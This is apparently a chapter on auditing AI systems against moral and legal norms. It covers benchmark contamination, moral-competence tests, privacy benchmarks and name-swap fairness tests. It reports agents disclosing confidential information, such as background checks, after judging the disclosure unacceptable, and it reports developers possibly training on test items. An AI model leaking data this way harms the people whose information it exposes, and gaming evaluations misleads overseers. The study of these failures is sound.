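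The objection is right that a panel can be mistaken, but a panel still differs from a nudity detector. Getting better at finding nudity does not bring a detector closer to applying the health exception. Panel members are trying to apply the norm itself, so they get closer to the right answer when they read more carefully, hear more of the context and answer criticism. They can also give reasons, which an outsider can test against the text of the rule. For legal norms, the final check in practice is a court with the authority to decide, although it can also be mistaken and a later court may overrule it.

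### When developers train on the test

Published test cases lose much of their value as evidence once developers train on them. HateCheck's cases have been public since its release, and Röttger and colleagues suggest writing extra training examples that resemble the tests a model failed. That is a sensible way to repair a model, but developers can't then use the same suite to check whether the repair extends to unfamiliar sentences. This problem can arise even if developers don't copy the tests directly. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that developers choose training examples closely resembling the tasks in SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

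A developer's access to test problems can cast doubt on its results even without evidence of misuse. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and used the results to advertise its o3 model. According to Branford and Kraft, the company's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and neither party disclosed the funding until the model's release.

Training on test cases does no harm if they cover everything the norm requires. If a park authority published a complete list of exempt number plates and a developer taught the system the whole list, the system would apply that exemption correctly. Training does harm when the published cases are only a sample and the system learns them without learning the exception. A tester can check for this by writing new pairs for the same features. A system that passes 97% of the published pairs but only 70% of equally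 difficult new ones has probably learned the published cases instead of the exception.

Keeping cases secret is the usual precaution. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the others private. In tests of norms, however, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the reference labels are right. The mistake in PolicyShiftGuard's nudity formula is visible only because its developers published the formula.

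A regulator could publish the list of features, the adopted reading of the norm and the reasons behind a sample of verdicts, while an independent auditor keeps the current test cases private. The auditor would publish the cases after use and write new ones for the next audit, which changes in the law will often require anyway. If the system runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every case the auditor submits, so the auditor should treat those cases as disclosed or have the vendor agree in writing not to keep them.

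## Testing reasons and actions as well as verdicts

A moderation system could leave up every breast cancer photograph in a test only because they all have the pink background of the October campaign. Its verdicts on the test would be correct, but it would remove a similar photograph with a white background. An office assistant built on a language model could say, when asked, that a job applicant's background check is confidential, and then paste it into an email to someone who shouldn't see it. A test that only compares verdicts with reference labels would miss both faults. An auditor can find the first by varying details of the photographs, such as the background, and the second by giving the assistant tasks and checking what it does.

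### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and co-authors distinguish two things a moral test could measure. *Moral performance* is producing morally appropriate outputs. *Moral competence* is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The distinction is similar to Raz's between conforming to a reason and complying with it, but Haas and co-authors draw it for a practical reason, which is that they expect competence to be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale. UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author Joshua May, describes three difficulties in testing for moral competence.

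The *facsimile problem* is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Models have learned from published moral test questions and the commentary on them, so they may give good answers from memory. Haas and co-authors therefore want testers to use questions that no model has seen, such as one about an unusual family relationship that results from artificial insemination. They also want testers to vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or required a brief open reply.

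*Moral multidimensionality* means that the right answer depends on many features of a situation. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should change relevant and irrelevant features one at a time, as in minimal pairs, and check that only the relevant ones affect the answer.

The last difficulty is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so one set of correct answers will not suit everyone. Haas and co-authors do not think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. This is less of a problem for legal norms, because a tester can state which jurisdiction and which reading of the law the test assumes.

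### Finding the features that matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored moral reasoning on five dimensions:

1. identifying the morally relevant features of a situation;
2. weighting their importance;
3. explaining why each feature matters;
4. combining these reasons into an overall judgement;
5. recognising what further information would help.

Their first experiment used 12 short cases from published datasets. Six language models and members of the public answered questions on all five dimensions. The researchers kept the best of four to six human answers for each case, and the first answer from each model. Another 590 people then compared answers two at a time and chose the better one on each dimension. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any dimension, and four models did significantly better at identifying relevant features.

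Kilov and colleagues suspected that the published cases had made the task too easy. Such cases usually leave out background detail, use words like "steal" that already imply a judgement, and end with an explicit dilemma. For a second experiment, they prepared 12 new cases that avoided loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

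The researchers report each model's result as log-odds relative to the human answers. A value of β means that a rater prefers the model's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). The table converts their results for identifying relevant features to these probabilities.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
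| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than the human answers at weighting features. No model differed significantly from the human answers in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion. The weakness was therefore in noticing what mattered, which a test that supplies a tidy summary of the facts doesn't measure.

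The experiment can't show which change to the cases caused the drop. The new cases were harder to read and weren't in the models' training data, and different people wrote and rated the answers. To separate these causes, the researchers could have presented each new case twice, once with the relevant features highlighted and once without. They also used GPT-4o to help rewrite the new cases, which may have made them easier for that model.

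The raters' preferences are another proxy. The raters scored the philosophers no higher than the members of the public on any dimension. This may be because philosophers are no better at such cases, or because untrained raters don't recognise a better analysis. Kilov and colleagues also warn that differences in writing style may have influenced the ratings.

### Whether the test or the model was at fault

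Seth Lazar, one of Kilov's co-authors, has since argued that much of the pessimism about models' moral reasoning comes from poor tests (Zhu and Lazar, 2026, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*). Zhu and Lazar reanalysed a different test from Kilov's, *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet, and an automated judge checks a model's answer against every criterion. Strong models score only about 60–75%.

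Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers listed everything worth considering, while the models wrote an analysis, which may reasonably leave some of it out. On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar asked models to list criteria instead, and measured how much of the philosophers' list the models' lists covered.

| Model | Score for its analysis | Coverage by its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
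| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' lists also had 2.26 times as many unique points, meaning points the other side's lists lacked, as the philosophers' lists did. But many of the models' unique points were about how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878.

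Zhu and Lazar then judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific to meet MoReBench's instructions, under which a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

The comparison of lists is good evidence that the original scores understated what the models could identify. The rewriting is weaker evidence, because more general criteria are easier to meet whether or not the original ones were faulty. Both models that did the rewriting were also among the 13 whose scores rose. The new measures also barely distinguish strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.5 points on the original score but by only 7.8 on coverage. Either small models can already identify most of the relevant considerations, or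 a long list of standard ones scores too highly on coverage.

These results are compatible with Kilov's because MoReBench uses carefully prepared dilemmas, like the published cases on which Kilov's models did well. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good criteria and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters. A tester who wants to know how a system will handle benefit claims should therefore give it the whole file, including the irrelevant letters, and record which facts it uses.

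### Judging a privacy norm and acting on it

A system that notices the right facts and reaches the right verdict may still not act on that verdict. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this for privacy, starting from *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow only in ways that suit its context. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and how it is sent. A patient's diagnosis can properly go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

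The researchers used US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and an online survey to collect 493 descriptions of inappropriate information flows. They developed each into a short story and then into a record of a software agent at work. In one example, John asks an agent to help with an email to his manager, and the agent finds a lunch with a recruiter in his calendar. The researchers asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable. Separately, they gave it the same record and had it write the final message.

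| Model | Judged the flow correctly | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |

GPT-4 misjudged only 2.4% of the cases, so in at least 24% of them it judged disclosure unacceptable and disclosed the information anyway. Claude 3 Sonnet did the same in at least 38% of cases. An instruction to protect privacy barely helped, reducing GPT-4's disclosures to 24.5% and Claude's to 37.3%.

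The high scores for judgement can't show that the models distinguished appropriate flows from inappropriate ones, because the correct answer to every question was "no". A model that called every disclosure unacceptable would have scored 100%. Llama 3 8B's low disclosure rate isn't evidence of good judgement either, since the model misjudged most cases and wrote less helpful messages than the larger models.

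*PrivacyAlign* (2026) also objects that the test used a small model from early 2024 to decide whether each message disclosed anything. That model agreed with human reviewers on 92% of the items in a check, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the gap. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that the test supplies all the context in advance and examines a single final action, whereas a working agent has to find the information itself.

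### Privacy tests of newer agents

Models still often disclose sensitive information in more realistic tests. *CI-Work* (2026) gave nine models workplace tasks that involved both necessary and sensitive information. The share of tasks with a violation ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 936 tasks in working copies of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send an update about a candidate, and the agent includes a confidential background-check record in its message to the hiring manager. The table gives the share of tasks in which an agent disclosed at least one protected item to someone who should not have received it.

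| Model and agent software | One run | At least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All these agents completed at least 95% of the tasks, so an auditor who measured only task success would have learned almost nothing about privacy. The same model also disclosed more in one piece of agent software than in another, so an auditor has to test the complete product. Agents were better at protecting information that looks sensitive. Across all 12 combinations of model and software, they disclosed an average of 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences.

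If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had an independent 32.5% chance of disclosing something in each run of every task, it would have disclosed something at least once in five runs on about 86% of tasks. The actual figure was 46.0%, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An auditor can examine those tasks to find what they have in common.

The percentages don't measure how often agents disclose private information in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept a task only if another agent had already failed it. They also worded the instructions to invite too much detail, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. Models generated and checked the privacy rules, although people validated some of the results.

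Guo and colleagues did not ask the agents whether the disclosures were acceptable, so the results can't show whether an agent misjudged the norm or judged it correctly and acted otherwise. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) addresses that question more directly, but its main example is an older, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A simple classifier could read the correct privacy norm from the model's internal activity, yet the model followed the norm in only 57.5% of 200 scenarios. This differs somewhat from a model stating the norm and then breaking it, because information inside a model doesn't always influence what it does.

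An auditor can measure the gap by asking about each case in one session and assigning the task in another. Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks in which disclosure would breach the norm:

| | Withheld the information | Disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said disclosure was unacceptable | 68 | 24 |
| Said disclosure was acceptable | 3 | 5 |

The agent judged 92 of the 100 cases correctly but disclosed the information in 29. Teaching it the rule could correct its judgement in only five of those 29, because it already gave the right answer when asked about the other 24. For those 24, the developer could try having the agent review each message before sending it. *PrivacyFlow* similarly separates reasoning about privacy from carrying out the task. The auditor should also include tasks in which the recipient needs the information, because an agent that never shares anything would pass all 100 of these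 cases.

### Decisions that change with a name

Testers can look for discriminatory influences that may never appear in a system's explanations. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. They made six versions of each profile, changing only the name to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. For each version, a model made a yes/no decision and gave a score: 0 to 100 for a job applicant's quality, one of five interest-rate tiers for a borrower, or one of five urgency levels for a patient.

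The main measures are the *flip rate* (the share of profiles whose decision differs between two names) and the *score gap* (the difference between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores). The researchers also varied how much deliberation they asked for. A model decided directly, reasoned first, imagined a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic, or had the option to request more information. Every decision was a single reply, and the models carried out no actions, although the paper's title uses the word "agent".

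Morla and colleagues reported a large disparity in an early version of the study but have withdrawn that claim. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the difference between two runs of the same profile. By chance alone, the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are. Two rolls of a die differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six rolls differ by 4.1. For normally distributed scores, the average gap among six is about 2.25 times the average difference between two without any discrimination, and the early version had reported a ratio of about 2.4.

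The current version covers 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B. Morla and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model, domain and type of deliberation for a consistent difference between the groups of names. Four combinations showed one, all in hiring. In those four, names suggesting white men had the lowest average scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. However, the test does not establish which group is lowest. In another combination, where the difference was just short of significance, names suggesting Black men scored lowest. Asking for more deliberation did not steadily increase the differences.

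Decisions also differed from those for the white male names, and the highest flip rate in any combination was 20.8%. But a model can give different decisions on two runs of an identical profile. If it approves a borderline applicant at random half the time, two runs will differ half the time, whatever the names are. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in only one of the 34 combinations, where Anthropic's Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with white male names (24 of 48) and 64.6% of those with Black female names (31 of 48). Each group's 48 decisions came from two runs of 24 profiles.

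The lack of significant results in lending and triage does not show that the models are unbiased there, because the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, though it could probably have detected a large one. Names also suggest social class, and raters often took the Hispanic names to belong to immigrants, so a model that treats names differently is not necessarily responding to race. Morla and colleagues describe the test as a screen to use before deployment and warn against treating a pass as proof of compliance.

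### When the reasons matter for compliance

Many legal duties, such as obeying a speed limit, concern only conduct. An agent that sends a background check to the wrong person can breach a confidentiality rule whether or not it judged the disclosure correctly. For these duties, a system's reasons are useful mainly as evidence of how it will behave in untested cases.

Under a ban on intentional discrimination, the reason for a decision matters as well as the verdict. Suppose two employers reject the same applicant, who lacks a required licence. One rejects her because she lacks the licence, and the other because of her race, without checking her qualifications. Both decisions match a reference label of "unqualified", but the second employer may have broken the law. To find out whether a hiring tool works like the second employer, an auditor has to change only the applicant's apparent race,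 and also test her with the licence.

Reasons also matter when the law requires an institution to state them, as the Digital Services Act does for removed posts. If the system gives a reason that played no part in the removal, the user will dispute the wrong point on appeal.

### Whether stated reasons show how a system decided

A critic can object that a model's stated reasons reveal little, because they are only more text and may not describe what produced the verdict. PrivacyLens gives this objection some support. Its models had to write a thought before acting, and some wrote about privacy and then disclosed the information anyway. AgentFairBench recorded no explanations, so it can show that a decision changed when the name changed, but not how the model would have justified it.

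A stated reason implies predictions about other cases, which a tester can check. If a lender's software gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, a sufficiently higher income should change the decision. If it gives two reasons, such as low income and a recent default, the tester has to remove both, since either could be enough for a refusal. The tester should also change facts that the explanation leaves out, such as the postcode. If a different postcode repeatedly turns the refusal into an approval, the explanation was incomplete at best.

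Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test models this way without reading their explanations or deciding which moral view is correct. They put nine models in three workplace dilemmas. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. They wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and then measured four properties on scales where 1 is best:

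- *Stability* (S): the choice stays the same when only the wording changes.
- *Monotonicity* (M): as the stakes rise, the choice may change in one direction but not back and forth.
- *Decisiveness* (D): repeated runs give mostly the same choice.
- *Pareto viability* (P): when everyone affected prefers one option and the rules permit it, the model chooses it.

If c is the share of those agreed cases in which the model makes the right choice, then P = 2c − 1. The overall score is (S × M × D × P)^(1/4), with any negative P counted as zero. A system that always acts scores 1 on the first three properties. But acting is right in only half of the agreed cases, so c is 0.5 and both P and the overall score are zero.

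No model did well throughout. For eight of the nine models, rewording a dilemma changed how often the model chose an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one comparison. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points. Results in one dilemma did not predict results in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a customer's questions about data policies.

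A system with a high score can still make serious mistakes, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 on the data policy dilemma although its P was only 0.43, so it made the wrong choice in more than a quarter of the agreed cases. It sometimes insisted on quoting a company's internal documents after learning that they contained errors. A system can also be consistently wrong, since these properties don't include the content of any norm. An auditor who knows what the law requires can add that content by specifying which changes should alter the verdict.

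Behavioural tests reveal only the influences that the tester thinks to vary. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not show whether models make moral judgements for the right kind of reasons in the stronger sense some philosophers intend. An auditor seldom needs to know this. A ban on racial discrimination, for example, requires that race not influence the decision, and a lender's software can meet that requirement without understanding why race is irrelevant to a loan.

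People's explanations can also be unreliable, and they are harder to check than software's. A recruiter who has rejected an applicant can't forget the file and read it again under another name. With software, an auditor can submit hundreds of versions of an application, changing one fact at a time, and compare the results with the stated reason.
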